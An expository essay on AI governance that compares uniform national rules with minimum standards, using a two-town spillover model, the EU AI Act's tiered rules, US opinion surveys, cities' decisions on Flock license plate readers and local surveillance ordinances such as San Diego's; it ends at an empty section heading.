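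Separate governments can also make the same mistake, because they copy one another. Several state laws use the training-compute threshold in Biden's order to define which models they cover. CSIS warned that more efficient methods could produce smaller models with the same dangerous abilities, which would fall below the threshold in every state that used it. The EU's AI Office can decide to cover such a model anyway, so the uniform rule is more adaptable on this point.

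The protection that separate rules give also depends on what they cover. If one city buys a faulty camera system, other cities can avoid the same mistake, but a state cannot keep out the harm from a dangerous model that another state allowed. The risk of making the same mistake everywhere is therefore a stronger objection to a uniform rule for local uses of AI than to one for developing the most dangerous models.

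Cihon and colleagues suggested giving central rules expiry dates and renegotiating them regularly, so that they can be changed before they do lasting harm. Jung wrote that a draft House bill of June 2026 used this idea by overriding state laws on model development for only three years. If the federal rule turned out badly, states would get their power back when the three years ended, but until then none of them could try a better one.

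## The argument for a common minimum that places may exceed

A uniform standard that proves too weak stays too weak everywhere until the government that wrote it changes it. Under a floor, a city or state can adopt a stricter standard in the meantime. Like advocates of uniform standards, supporters of a floor hold that some harms from AI cross borders and that no place should be free to ignore them. They also accept Oates's point that places want different things, but they would let places act on those differences only by being stricter.

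### When many authorities work as a system

American metropolitan areas often contain dozens of towns, school boards and water districts. In the mid-twentieth century many scholars called this arrangement chaotic and recommended merging these bodies into one government. The political scientist Vincent Ostrom questioned this view in 1961 with Tiebout and Robert Warren. They called such areas *polycentric*, meaning that they had "many centers of decision making that are formally independent of each other". They treated whether the centers worked together as a question to answer case by case.

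They argued that independent authorities can become a system if they compete and so watch each other, sign contracts and cooperate, or can take their conflicts to a central body. Their behavior then becomes fairly predictable even though nobody runs the whole system. Polycentric oversight therefore leaves room for a higher government, which may settle their conflicts.

Elinor Ostrom, who was married to Vincent and won the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, spent decades looking at how such arrangements worked. Early on she studied a groundwater basin on the California coast where cities and private companies had pumped so much water that seawater was getting in. The users met monthly in a private association, faced each other in court, lobbied the legislature and eventually asked citizens to back a special district to replenish the water.

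In the 1970s she and her colleagues studied police departments. Reformers wanted to merge small departments because they expected large ones to be more efficient. The researchers compared departments in Indianapolis, Chicago and St. Louis, and others repeated the work in Grand Rapids and Nashville. None of these studies found a large centralized department that outperformed smaller ones serving similar neighborhoods. A study of 80 metropolitan areas found that departments rarely duplicated one another's services. Areas were more efficient when many departments served residents directly, and also when only a few organizations handled support work such as radio communication and crime laboratories.

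That division of labor suits AI fairly well because cities and states could make their own decisions while relying on a few shared evaluators, such as CAISI, for tests they cannot run themselves.

The police studies are weaker evidence about harm to outsiders. They measured how well departments served their own neighborhoods, long before an officer could search another town's camera records. Ostrom also thought small communities benefited from being able to hire a larger producer and change the contract if they were dissatisfied. Saratoga had hired the county sheriff in this way, but its police could no longer use its cameras because the county's supervisors had decided for everyone.

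By the Ostroms' criteria, American oversight of AI is only partly a system. State legislators watch one another. New York's, for example, adopted California's revenue threshold for frontier developers. Cities share much less, and many keep the results of their AI projects in internal files. The central body is the weakest part, because Congress has passed no general AI law and courts settle only the conflicts that somebody sues over. A common minimum would give the states a shared point of reference and leave their other decisions independent.

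Some writers now use "polycentric" more broadly. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) treats certain advanced AI systems as a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises, and proposes a polycentric arrangement in which the four check one another. It does not claim that the systems are persons. But the centers the Ostroms described could make contracts and go to court, and it is hard to see how an AI system would do either on its own behalf.

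### Why a floor is not the mirror image of a ceiling

The legal scholar William Buzbee argued in *Asymmetrical Regulation* (2007) that federal floors and ceilings differ in kind. In his account, a floor lets other authorities add to the federal government's decision, while a ceiling leaves them nothing to decide. Buzbee preferred to call a ceiling a "unitary federal choice".

A ceiling can shut out courts, among other authorities. An injured person's lawsuit under state law can force a company to hand over documents that no regulator has requested. Plaintiffs and juries also have different incentives from an agency's staff. Buzbee considered the loss of these sources of information and pressure a disadvantage of ceilings.

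A rule has a substantial chance of being wrong or going out of date, because regulators often depend on the companies they regulate for information, industries gain influence over agencies, and legislatures are slow to return to a subject. Under a floor, a state that notices the problem can act at once, and its experience may prompt the federal government to reconsider. Under a ceiling, the mistake lasts until the institution that made it corrects it. This matters a great deal for AI, where a definition based on training compute can become outdated within a few years.

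Supporters of free markets reply that they want a single decision because companies can plan around it. Floors do make planning harder, and Buzbee (2009) acknowledged that companies under them often face several lawmakers with overlapping requirements. According to the Center for Progressive Reform's *Scholar Authors Discuss Their Books on Preemption, Part Two*, certainty justifies full preemption only in rare cases. One is when physical requirements conflict, for instance if one state required a truck part that another prohibited. The other is when rules differ so much that manufacturers lose the savings of large-scale production.

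The center is a network of scholars who favor strong regulation, and a company would probably consider the cases more common. Still, the test is useful for AI. A developer can publish a safety plan for California and report incidents to New York without changing its model. If two states required incompatible changes to the model, the developer would have a much better argument for a single rule, since it trains one model for the whole country. Congress could also limit a ceiling to subjects on which it has written its own rules, as Bullock (2025) recommended in *AI Federalism*.

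Buzbee's asymmetry has a limit. States cannot correct a floor that is too high, just as they cannot correct a ceiling that is too low. Only the EU, for instance, could soften its requirement that companies' staff understand AI. The case for floors is therefore strongest for people who think governments usually err by being too lax. The White House believes that excessive strictness is the larger danger with AI.

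Air pollution regulation has long had a common minimum. The Environmental Protection Agency sets national air quality standards, and California and Connecticut have adopted stricter ones. A scholar writing in the Center for Progressive Reform's *CPR Scholar Authors Discuss Their New Books on Federal Preemption* thought this had worked well and that the extra protection was worth the loss of uniformity.

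### Two towns and a spillover

Koethenbuerger's model of spillovers compared local choice with a single amount for everyone. An invented example in the spirit of Oates shows what happens when a common minimum is also an option.

Suppose that two neighboring towns each choose how strict to be about AI surveillance. Town 1's residents would like a strictness of *a₁* and Town 2's would like *a₂*. A town loses more and more as its rule moves away from what its residents want. It also gains *k* from each unit of the other town's strictness, because the neighbor's rule protects its residents when they drive through. If *sᵢ* is the town's own strictness and *sⱼ* the other town's, its welfare is

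Uᵢ = −(sᵢ − aᵢ)² + k·sⱼ

Each town left to itself will choose aᵢ, the strictness its residents want, because it can't control its neighbor's rule and ignores the benefit its own rule gives the neighbor. The best outcome for the two together is stricter. Each town should tighten its rule, sᵢ, until its own loss per unit of added strictness, 2(sᵢ − aᵢ), equals the neighbor's gain, *k*, which happens at sᵢ = aᵢ + k/2.

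Any other choice gives the two towns a combined loss equal to the square of its distance from that point. Under local choice each town is k/2 too lax, so together they lose 2 × (k/2)², or k²/2. The best uniform standard is the average of *a₁* and *a₂* plus k/2. It is too strict for one town and too lax for the other, by half of their disagreement in each case, so the total loss is (a₁ − a₂)²/2. Uniformity therefore beats local choice when the spillover, *k*, is larger than the disagreement, the difference between *a₁* and *a₂*.

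A common minimum can do better than both local choice and a uniform standard. For a₁ = 2 and a₂ = 6, the table shows each town's strictness and the total loss compared with the best outcome.

| Arrangement | Moderate spillover (k = 3) | Large spillover (k = 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Best outcome | 3.5 and 7.5; loss 0 | 5 and 9; loss 0 |
| Local choice | 2 and 6; loss 4.5 | 2 and 6; loss 18 |
| Best uniform standard | 5.5 and 5.5; loss 8 | 7 and 7; loss 8 |
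| Floor that raises only the laxer town | 3.5 and 6; loss 2.25 | 5 and 6; loss 9 |

With the moderate spillover, a floor of 3.5 brings Town 1 to its best level and leaves Town 2 at 6. A loss of 2.25 remains because Town 2 would ideally go up to 7.5, and a floor below its own choice gives it no reason to. With the large spillover, this shortfall is more serious, and a floor of 5 does slightly worse than the uniform standard. The higher government could instead set the floor at 7. Both towns would then choose 7, for a loss of 8, so the floor would in effect be a uniform standard.

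As long as strictness helps the neighbor, the best floor in this model is never worse than the best uniform standard. Suppose a uniform standard becomes a floor that towns may exceed. If Town 2 wants a stricter standard, it moves up to its preferred level, which is closer to the best outcome for both towns. Otherwise nothing changes. The best floor is also never worse than local choice, because a floor low enough to bind nobody is the same as local choice.

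However, the gain is unevenly divided. At k = 3, the floor of 3.5 raises Town 2's welfare from 6 to 10.5 but lowers Town 1's from 18 to 15.75, so Town 1 has a good reason to vote against it. A payment worth 3 from Town 2 to Town 1 would leave both better off than under local choice, which is one reason higher governments often combine minimum standards with grants.

If a neighbor's strictness does harm, *k* is negative. Each town left to itself is then too strict, so the remedy is a ceiling instead of a floor. At *k* = −3, a ceiling of 4.5 lowers Town 2's strictness from 6 and leaves Town 1's at 2. The loss is 2.25, compared with 4.5 under local choice. Town 1 can still be laxer than the ceiling, so this is a milder measure than Buzbee's unitary choice.

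Much of the dispute about frontier developers is over whether *k* is positive or negative. The White House fears that the strictest state's rules will burden people across the country, which makes *k* negative. Someone who fears a mass-casualty accident thinks that one state's safety rules protect people in all the others, which makes *k* large and positive. Both effects can be real, and *k* is the protection minus the burden. For a town's cameras, *k* is probably positive but small, since a neighboring town's rule matters only to people who visit.

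### What the model leaves out

The higher government in the model knows what each town wants and how large the spillover is, and it tries to maximize the two towns' total welfare. A real legislature may instead give in to lobbying. Suppose *k* is 3 and companies persuade the legislature to set the level at 2, which suits the laxer town. If that level is a floor, the total welfare loss is 4.5, the same as with no common rule. If it is a uniform standard, the loss is 32.5, because Town 2 has to come down to 2 as well. This illustrates Buzbee's argument about capture. The model also illustrates the objection to that argument, because if the level is mistakenly set at 10, the loss is 48.5 under either a floor or a uniform standard.

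The model also leaves out enforcement. It treats a town's strictness as what happens in practice, but a real floor can exist on paper and have little effect. The places that did not want the rule often have to enforce it, and they have the least reason to spend money on doing so. A floor may therefore need a central inspector, which would cancel some of the savings from leaving things to local authorities.

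The model also assumes that everyone already knows the right answers, so it leaves out one of the main attractions of a floor, that some state may find a better rule by trying it. But under a floor, states can only experiment with stricter rules. If the minimum is unnecessary, no state can show this by doing without it. A floor therefore suits a problem where lax experiments are dangerous better than one where nobody knows whether regulation is needed.

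The model also doesn't count what companies spend on meeting two sets of rules. If that cost exceeded 5.75 in the model's units at k = 3, the uniform standard would beat the floor. The size of the real cost matters more to the choice between them than anything in Oates's theorem. The model also leaves out competition between towns for business. If competition pushed Town 1 below the level its residents wanted, a floor would be worth more than the table shows.

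The hardest problem for a common minimum is that a rule can often be stricter in one respect and laxer in another. To find out whether hiring software discriminates, a company may need data on applicants' ethnicity or health, which privacy law protects. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act, shows that EU legislators let providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data in exceptional cases to detect and correct bias, provided that nothing else will do and that they limit access to the data and later delete it. A country that banned this use entirely would be stricter about privacy and perhaps laxer about discrimination. Nobody could say whether it had exceeded the minimum without deciding which right mattered more.

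### Fixed and national rules in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act applies each of the three positions to different subjects. It is mostly uniform for companies that sell AI. A firm that makes hiring software will have to meet the same requirements in all 27 member states, and no country can add its own requirements for selling it. The Act also sets a common list of banned practices. For example, nobody may build a facial recognition database by indiscriminately scraping faces from the internet or security camera footage, and employers and schools may not use AI to infer people's emotions except for medical or safety reasons.

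The legislators worried that differing rules would split the market, which would add costs for companies. The two-town model leaves out these costs, which matter much more for a product sold in 27 countries than for a single town's cameras.

Under the European Union's AI Act, countries can keep laws that limit AI incidentally, as long as those laws are not specific to AI and pursue other legitimate aims. The recitals that explain the Act give general labor law and the protection of minors as examples. National security is each country's own responsibility, and the Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, so countries make their own choices there.

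The Act's protections for workers are a minimum. Member states may keep or pass laws on employers' use of AI that are more favorable to workers, and they may allow collective agreements that go further. A government or a union could therefore press for limits on emotion recognition even where the Act's safety exception permits it. The same software can thus be subject to a uniform rule when a company sells it and to a minimum standard when an employer uses it.

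The rules on live facial recognition by the police are more complicated. They cover any system that identifies people at a distance in public spaces without significant delay, from their faces or other bodily features. The Act bans police use with exceptions for three purposes:

- finding particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, and missing persons;
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life or a genuine threat of terrorism;
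- locating or identifying suspects in certain serious crimes.

A member state must pass a law before its police can use any of these exceptions. It may allow all of them, some or none. It must also specify which crimes qualify. Each one must carry a maximum sentence of at least four years in that country, so the same crime could qualify in one member state and not in another.

Countries that allow the technology must still meet the common conditions. The police have to assess the effect on fundamental rights and get approval from a court or an independent authority for each use. In an emergency they can start without approval, but they must request it within 24 hours, and if it is refused they must stop and delete the results. They may use the system only to confirm the identity of a person they are specifically looking for. A country can add conditions or refuse to allow the technology,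 but it cannot drop any of the common conditions.

Under an ordinary floor, a state that does nothing gets the minimum protection, but here it gets the maximum, because the ban remains until the national parliament acts. *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act*, a guide by the European digital rights group EDRi, points out that inaction amounts to a ban. It also argues that countries may restrict or ban identification from recorded footage and extend the limits to private companies. The Act's wording supports at least the claim about recorded footage, since it lets countries pass "more restrictive laws" on remote identification without confining them to live systems.

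The freedom to differ has drawn criticism. An expert quoted in Biometric Update's *All eyes on AI Act exemptions* expected some fragmentation between countries, while rights groups complained that the police exceptions weakened the protection. The minimum is also not quite universal, because Denmark and Ireland have older opt-outs from EU law on policing and justice. The ban on live police identification does not bind Denmark in that field, and it binds Ireland only where it takes part in the related EU rules on police or judicial cooperation.

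The uniform parts of the Act are also arriving late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), which the Parliament's researchers updated in October 2026, gives the current dates:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | The original bans, including the one on live identification by police |
| August 2, 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models |
| August 2, 2026 | Most other rules, and enforcement of those already in force |
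| December 2, 2026 | The new bans on sexual images made without consent and on child abuse material |
| December 2, 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and policing |
| August 2, 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI built into products that already have EU safety rules |

The last two dates come from the amending law, which took effect on July 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). Part of the delay was due to late technical standards. These had been due in April 2025 and then in August 2025, and by October 2026 the European standards bodies had published one of them, on quality management. Existing EU law on discrimination and data protection still covers hiring software, but the Act leaves member states little room to write temporary rules for the companies that sell it. A country that wants stronger protection in hiring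 before December 2027 therefore has to rely mainly on its power to regulate employers.

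## Do communities want different things from AI?

Under Oates's theorem, local choice has no advantage when all communities want the same thing, so the strength of the argument that local rules fit people better depends on how much communities differ in what they want.

People can disagree strongly about AI even when opinion is split the same way everywhere. Suppose 60% of residents in every city want license plate readers and 40% do not. Letting each city decide would help nobody, because every city would make the same choice and leave 40% of its residents unhappy. Local choice helps when people who disagree live in different places.

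### Disagreement within and between places

Suppose two cities with 100,000 adults each let the majority decide whether to have cameras. A uniform rule would instead put cameras in both cities or in neither, whichever disappoints fewer people.

| Share wanting cameras in City A and City B | People disappointed by the better uniform rule | People disappointed under local choice |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 10% | 100,000 | 20,000 |
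| 60% and 40% | 100,000 | 80,000 |
| 60% and 55% | 85,000 | 85,000 |

When the cities are nearly unanimous in opposite directions, local choice spares 80,000 people an outcome they don't want. When support for cameras is 60% in one city and 40% in the other, the cities still vote differently, but local choice spares only 20,000. At 60% and 55%, local choice makes no difference because both cities choose cameras. The table counts a mild preference the same as a strong one, which matters if a few residents have much more to fear from the cameras than the rest.

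Many rules are matters of degree, such as how long the police may keep data. For these rules, even a small difference between two cities' average views makes a single rule for both fit slightly worse. Statisticians can split the total variation in people's views into variation within places and variation between places' averages. Because a city that sets one rule for all its residents can do nothing about the variation within it, local choice can only remove the misfit that comes from differences between places.

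### What surveys find in American states

The Civic Health and Institutions Project (CHIP50), run by researchers at several universities, surveyed nearly 21,000 Americans online between April and June 2025, according to Northeastern University's *Half of US adults now use AI*. The survey asked whether federal regulation of AI would go too far or not far enough. Nationally, 41% of respondents said not far enough, 27% said too far, and the rest were unsure, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

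The Shorenstein Center's *AI across America* (2025) found that in every state, more people worried about too little AI regulation than about too much. The margin was 48% to 20% in Missouri but only 36% to 31% in New York. Worry about too little regulation was highest in Missouri and Washington, and worry about too much was highest in New York and Tennessee, so the states did not divide along party lines.

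Across the 39 states that Stanford HAI charts, the share answering "not far enough" ranged from 34% in Mississippi to 48% in Missouri and Washington, with a standard deviation of about 3.5 percentage points. These differences are small compared with the disagreement within each state. By a rough calculation, differences between states account for only about 0.5% of the total variation in people's answers. Even this is probably too high, because with an average of about 420 respondents per state, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 2.4 points if opinion were identical everywhere.

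The gap between age groups was about as large as the largest gaps between states. Of people aged 65 and over, 51% thought regulation would not go far enough, compared with 36% of those aged 30 to 49. Democrats and Republicans were five points apart, and city and rural residents were one point apart.

The question was general, however. Someone who wants strict rules may still doubt that Washington will write good ones. About a third of respondents had no view, and opinion could diverge between states as these people form one.

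Surveys with more specific questions have also found broad agreement. *Common Ground 2026* (2026), from the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, surveyed 19,564 adults in 11 competitive states and 28 competitive congressional districts. Support for a new federal agency to oversee AI ranged from 75% to 83% across these places. Between 71% and 85% wanted AI programs that make critical decisions, such as those on loans or hiring, to pass a government test before use. Support varied most for government audits of such programs already in use, from 58% to 77%. Every proposal had majority support in every place, so a yes-or-no vote would have produced the same rules everywhere.

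The survey in the Program for Public Consultation's *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026) was likely to find agreement. It tested policies that had already won support from both parties in earlier national surveys, whose respondents read a briefing and weighed arguments before answering. It also covered only competitive states and districts, which leaves out the most partisan parts of the country. A national survey by the University of Maryland partly fills this gap with one question, on a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, which 71% of people in very red states and 76% in very blue ones favored.

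State averages can also hide differences between towns. In its 2025 survey of Californians, the Carnegie Endowment found notable geographic divides within the state but substantial agreement between Republicans and Democrats. All these surveys deal mainly with national policy, so they are weak evidence about whether residents want cameras at their own intersections.

### Larger differences between countries

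Opinion varies more from country to country. In spring 2025, the polling company Ipsos asked 23,216 adults in 30 countries whether they trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly. Stanford HAI reports that 81% did in Singapore but only 31% in the United States, the lowest share in any country surveyed.

Trust is an imperfect guide to which rules people want. A Singaporean and an American might favor the same limit on police use of AI and differ only in whether they trust their own governments to respect it. A separate survey by Ipsos and Google came closer to measuring priorities by having people choose between advancing science and medicine through AI innovation and protecting industries through regulation. The share choosing innovation ranged from 46% in India to 71% in Nigeria.

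Poland and Ireland are both subject to the EU's AI Act but differed on this question. In Poland 67% chose innovation, while in Ireland 48% did and slightly more chose regulation. A rule that struck the balance most Poles wanted might therefore disappoint a small majority in Ireland. But people in all 30 countries of the first survey wanted companies to disclose their use of AI, with 79% in favor overall, so a uniform disclosure rule would probably suit people almost everywhere.

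### How many places dropped Flock

Councils deciding whether to keep license plate readers have to choose a particular system and live with the result, so their decisions are a useful check on the surveys. Several groups count the places that have dropped Flock's readers, and their totals differ because they count different things.

The Institute for Justice (2026) counts only places that canceled their contracts, not those that paused their cameras or switched to another company. According to The Signal's *Growing number of cities getting rid of flock cameras* (2026), its database also covers vendors other than Flock. Secure Justice's *Flock Termination Tracker* also counts suspensions. Volunteers help maintain it, and its dates are approximate. Common Dreams (2026) reported that another project, Ban Flock Cameras, had a much lower count in the spring.

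| Tracker | Starting point | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Institute for Justice | Start of 2025 | 137 by August 28, 2026; 284 by October 22 |
| Secure Justice | 2021 | 214 by about the end of August 2026 |
| Ban Flock Cameras | August 2021 | 82 by May 2026 |

All three trackers come from opponents of the cameras, but their counts are all consistent with departures being rare until late 2025 and then rising quickly. Of the 214 departures on Secure Justice's list, 165 came in the first eight months of 2026, according to TechSpot (2026). Ninety came in August, four times as many as in July. The Institute for Justice's total then doubled in eight weeks.

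Flock replied that new city partnerships had outpaced nonrenewals by about ten to one in 2026, but it did not give the number of new customers. If "nonrenewals" meant all 165 departures, Flock would have gained about 1,650 customers in eight months, a third of the 5,000 communities it serves. If the word covered only expired contracts and not early cancellations by councils, the gain could be much smaller.

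Flock Safety made this claim before most of the autumn's cancellations. In October it cut its staff by 18% through voluntary departures (Primack, *Flock is laying off 28% of its staff*, 2026), and in December it laid off another 391 people after slower-than-expected growth (ABC News, *Flock Safety cuts 28% of workforce, vows new safeguards*, 2026). Since the company was still growing, new customers may well outnumber those leaving, though perhaps no longer by ten to one.

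### Why places left or stayed

If values decided which AI systems communities accept, places with similar politics should have made similar choices. Early on, they often did. Michigan Public's *Why some cities are ditching their Flock license plate readers* (2026) reported in February that at least 30 places had dropped the cameras, including the liberal college towns of Flagstaff, Cambridge, Eugene and Santa Cruz. Many residents feared that the data would help the Trump administration deport immigrants.

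By August the pattern no longer held. Tempe, Arizona, where about 63% of voters back Democrats, turned off its Flock cameras on August 26. Three hours later Cave Creek, a small Republican-leaning town north of Phoenix, did the same. *Flock is going from the center of the surveillance debate* (Gioino, 2026) reported that they were at least the ninth and tenth municipalities in the state to drop or restrict Flock within a year.

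Tempe and Cave Creek were both concerned about misuse of the cameras. Tempe's monthly audits had found none, and its mayor agreed that the cameras had helped the police, but he thought the risk was too great. Cave Creek's officials cited misuse elsewhere and concluded that they could not guarantee residents' privacy once other agencies could search the data. Someone had also stolen one of the town's cameras.

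Conservatives and liberals who opposed Flock Safety's license plate cameras often distrusted different parts of government. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, said that a drive to a roadside store was "none of the government's damn business", according to The Record's *Where the backlash against Flock Safety is having the biggest impact* (2026). In Flagstaff, a resident objected to how the current federal administration was using data. Both complaints led to decisions against the cameras in 2026, but a council worried mainly about Trump's immigration policy might take them back under another president.

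Values also change too slowly to explain why cancellations quadrupled in a month, but news spreads faster. Gioino noted that by late August a *Washington Post* investigation had found more than 50 officers accused, charged or convicted of misusing license plate readers. Places without a scandal of their own could learn from those that had one, roughly as Brandeis hoped, though the lesson came from police abuse rather than a planned experiment.

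Local incidents still mattered in some places. The Record reported that an audit in Los Angeles found that police had investigated 161 car owners within two months because Flock had wrongly flagged their cars as stolen. The police department declined to renew its contract with Flock in July 2026, mainly because the terms gave the company ownership of the data, but it was still negotiating afterwards.

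Campaigns turned many of these worries into votes. Briefly's *Local Communities Are Winning Against ALPR Surveillance*, a repost of a review by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found that successful campaigns combined a committed council member, organized residents and technical help. Flagstaff's police limited data sharing to two local agencies and cut the retention period from 30 days to 14, but opponents of the cameras dominated the public comments and the council ended the contract. The mayor had hoped tighter rules would be enough, but decided that the community had lost trust in Flock. A similar city without such a campaign might have kept its cameras.

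Budgets seem to matter less, except when a higher level of government withdraws the money. Cost was among the complaints TechSpot listed, but Tempe's contract was worth only $80,000. In Texas, El Paso and several smaller places ended their contracts after the governor's funding order of August 28. Those decisions may reflect the governor's wishes as much as local residents' wishes.

Dunwoody, Georgia, a suburb of Atlanta, shows why a council might keep its Flock cameras. According to Lee's *Cities Are Rethinking Flock Cameras*, 85% of crime in the city of 51,000 people occurs in its large shopping and office areas, and shoplifting has cost it stores and jobs. The council delayed the contract renewal twice, negotiated more safeguards and then approved it. Dunwoody may value privacy as much as Tempe does but get more from the cameras. Oates's argument covers this case too, because a service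 can benefit some places more than others even when their residents have the same values.

These cases cannot show which cause matters most. The trackers list departures but not renewals, and reporters write more often about a council that cancels than about one that does nothing. Many places that stayed may never have held a vote.

### How badly one rule would fit

How well a uniform rule fits local preferences depends on what the rule covers. In League City, 46% of voters wanted to keep the cameras and 54% did not, according to the unofficial count Percival reported. A national rule requiring cameras would have gone against 54% of those voters, while the city's own decision went against 46%. Local choice therefore reduced the share of voters on the losing side by only eight percentage points. Most of the disagreement was within the city, so no division of power between governments could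 have removed it.

Local votes on data centers, the buildings that house the computers behind AI, were much more alike. Voters favored limits in 40 of 41 local ballot contests on November 3, 2026 (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*). They approved complete bans in California, Florida and Ohio. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, which rejected a review requirement. This suggests that a national limit would suit many communities. But such measures tend to reach the ballot where people already object to data centers, so the count probably leaves out towns that welcome them.

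On license plate readers, councils disagree most sharply about whether to have them at all. A national ban would remove them from Dunwoody and thousands of other places that have kept them, some by choice and some by default. A national requirement would override Tempe, whose council does not want a replacement from any company.

Councils disagree much less about the terms. Lee reported that Fitchburg, Wisconsin, decided not to renew with Flock and gave its police 120 days to find a provider that offered more control over the data. The mayor stressed that the city was not against the technology. Dunwoody also wanted safeguards, but negotiated them with Flock. A common minimum standard for who may search the data would probably have suited both cities, even though Fitchburg left Flock and Dunwoody renewed.

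## Can a city council judge a surveillance system?

A city council often votes on license plate readers only because a contract is up for renewal or an officer has misused the system. In cities with a surveillance-technology ordinance, the vote is routine. Police and other city departments must describe a tool publicly and get the council's permission before they buy or use it, then report on it every year. Judging these tools is hard for council members because few of them know much about software and most of their information comes from the department that wants the tool.

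### How the ordinances work

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) wrote the model for local surveillance laws. Its California branches drafted one in 2014, and Santa Clara County passed the first such ordinance in 2016, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which campaigns for these laws. Also in 2016, the ACLU published sample legislation for the whole country, called Community Control Over Police Surveillance. The legal scholar Mailyn Fidler counted 14 places with such rules in *Fourteen Places Have Passed Local Surveillance Laws. Here's How They're Doing* (2020). EFF later counted 18, and the legal scholar Vincent Southerland counted more than 20 in *Using Community Control and Oversight Laws to Resist and Abolish Police Surveillance*. Thousands of places have license plate readers, so very few of them have such an ordinance.

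San Diego passed its version, which city officials call the Transparent and Responsible Use of Surveillance Technology (TRUST) Ordinance, in August 2022 and amended it in 2023 and 2024. The amended text, San Diego City Council's *Ordinance Number O-21762* (2024), contains all the usual steps.

The ordinance requires review of surveillance technology, which it defines as any device or software for collecting or analyzing information that someone could link to a person or group. This includes license plate readers, facial recognition, drones, gunshot detectors, body-worn cameras and crime-forecasting software. The ordinance lists 17 exemptions. Many are mundane, such as office printers, parking-enforcement devices and medical equipment, but a few are significant, including security cameras on city buildings and police databases that other agencies run. Officers whom the police chief assigns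 to a federal task force do not have to follow the ordinance in that work.

One exemption that could become important for AI covers software the police use to analyze data from tools the council has already approved. A new program that searches old camera footage for a person's clothing or way of walking might therefore need no review. But another clause requires the council's approval when a department uses a tool for a new purpose or in a new manner, so it is unclear how far the exemption reaches.

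For a tool that needs review, the department writes an impact report and a use policy. The impact report explains how the tool works, where it will operate, what it costs, whether a vendor will hold the data and whether it might affect marginalized communities more than others. The department also has to compare the tool with alternatives, including some that involve no surveillance, and describe how the tool has performed elsewhere, including any known failures or abuses. The use policy specifies who may search the data and why, how long the city keeps it, who else may see it, and what happens to employees who break the rules. Once the council adopts the policy, it is legally binding.

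The department must hold a public meeting in every council district where it plans to use the tool. It also sends both documents to the Privacy Advisory Board, a panel of community members, before asking companies for bids. The board has 90 days to recommend approval, propose changes, object or take no position. If the board misses the deadline, the department can go to the council without its advice.

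The council may approve the tool only if it finds that the benefits to the community outweigh the costs, that the city will safeguard civil rights and liberties, and that no effective alternative would cost less and intrude less. If the council has not approved an existing tool within four meetings of first considering it, the city must stop using it. Inaction by the council therefore hurts the department, unlike inaction by the board, which helps it. In an emergency, a department can use an unapproved tool, but it must tell the council and the board immediately and stop when the emergency ends.

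By February 1 each year, the department must report how it used each tool, who it shared data with, what residents complained about and what any audits found. It must also list software updates that changed what the tool can do. This requirement suits AI well because a vendor can add a new kind of search to cameras that a council approved years earlier. The San Diego Privacy Advisory Board's *A Guide for Complying with the TRUST Ordinance* (2026) tells departments that they must now watch vendors' updates closely. After the board advises on the report, the council can keep, change or withdraw its approval.

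Finally, people can sue the city over a serious violation that affected them and recover at least $1,000. They must give notice first, and the city has a defense if it fixes the problem within 30 days. A court can award the winner no more than $15,000 in legal fees. EFF opposes both kinds of limit because it thinks a chance to fix the problem encourages departments to ignore the rules until somebody threatens to sue, and a low cap on fees means only people with money can go to court. It also warns against letting departments invoke an emergency to protect property, as San Diego does, because the police can always make that claim at a large protest.

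### What happened after cities passed them

Fidler looked at whether the 14 places were following their own procedures.

| Status in 2020 | Places |
|---|---|
| Approving tools or policies and publishing reports | Santa Clara County, Oakland, Davis, Seattle |
| Publishing reports only, so far | Cambridge, Berkeley, San Francisco |
| Inactive | Somerville, Lawrence, Yellow Springs, Palo Alto |
| Too new to judge | Madison, New York City |
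| Unable to verify | Nashville |

Oversight was active in seven places and inactive in four. The inactive places tended to be smaller, and Fidler thought their police might not have bought anything that needed review. Fidler considered these results promising, but a council that approved every request would still count as active.

Fidler was more critical of how the ordinances dealt with vendors. Companies often require the police to sign a secrecy agreement before selling them a tool. These agreements can keep the tool out of court, where a judge might rule on whether the police used it lawfully. Only Oakland, Lawrence and Yellow Springs banned them. Seattle and Berkeley required the police to publish them. Fidler found this disappointing because a city council, unlike a court, can refuse such terms.

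San Diego's later ordinance goes further than most of the first 14. It voids any secrecy agreement that conflicts with it and requires the city to publish its surveillance contracts as far as the law allows. Publishing a contract helps only if reviewers have time to read it. Berkeley's police oversight board received Flock's main contract on the afternoon of March 10, 2026, and could review it only briefly before writing to the council (Berkeley PAB, 2026). The council was also considering three more Flock proposals, which would put the police department's fixed cameras, community video feeds and drones on the same company's platform as its existing license plate readers. Ordinances usually treat each tool separately, so a council could approve four requests that each seem reasonable and end up with a combined system that nobody had assessed.

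Southerland studied the few places whose ordinances include an advisory body, using public records, news reports and conversations with people who run the process. The laws made police technology more visible, at least when the police complied, but the advisory bodies lacked power and capacity. Apart from bans on particular technologies, Southerland found "scant evidence" that the laws had been central in stopping any police tool.

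Even the bans on facial recognition have gaps. *New CCOPS on the Beat* (DeGroff and Cahn, 2021) lists 13 bans in cities, towns and one state, seven of which let officials use results that someone else had produced. A city can also weaken its protections after adopting them. In July 2026, San Francisco's supervisors were due to consider a large bill that would reduce oversight of surveillance technology, according to *Provision in Megabill Could Lead to More Surveillance in SF* (Bultman, 2026).

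### San Diego's backlog

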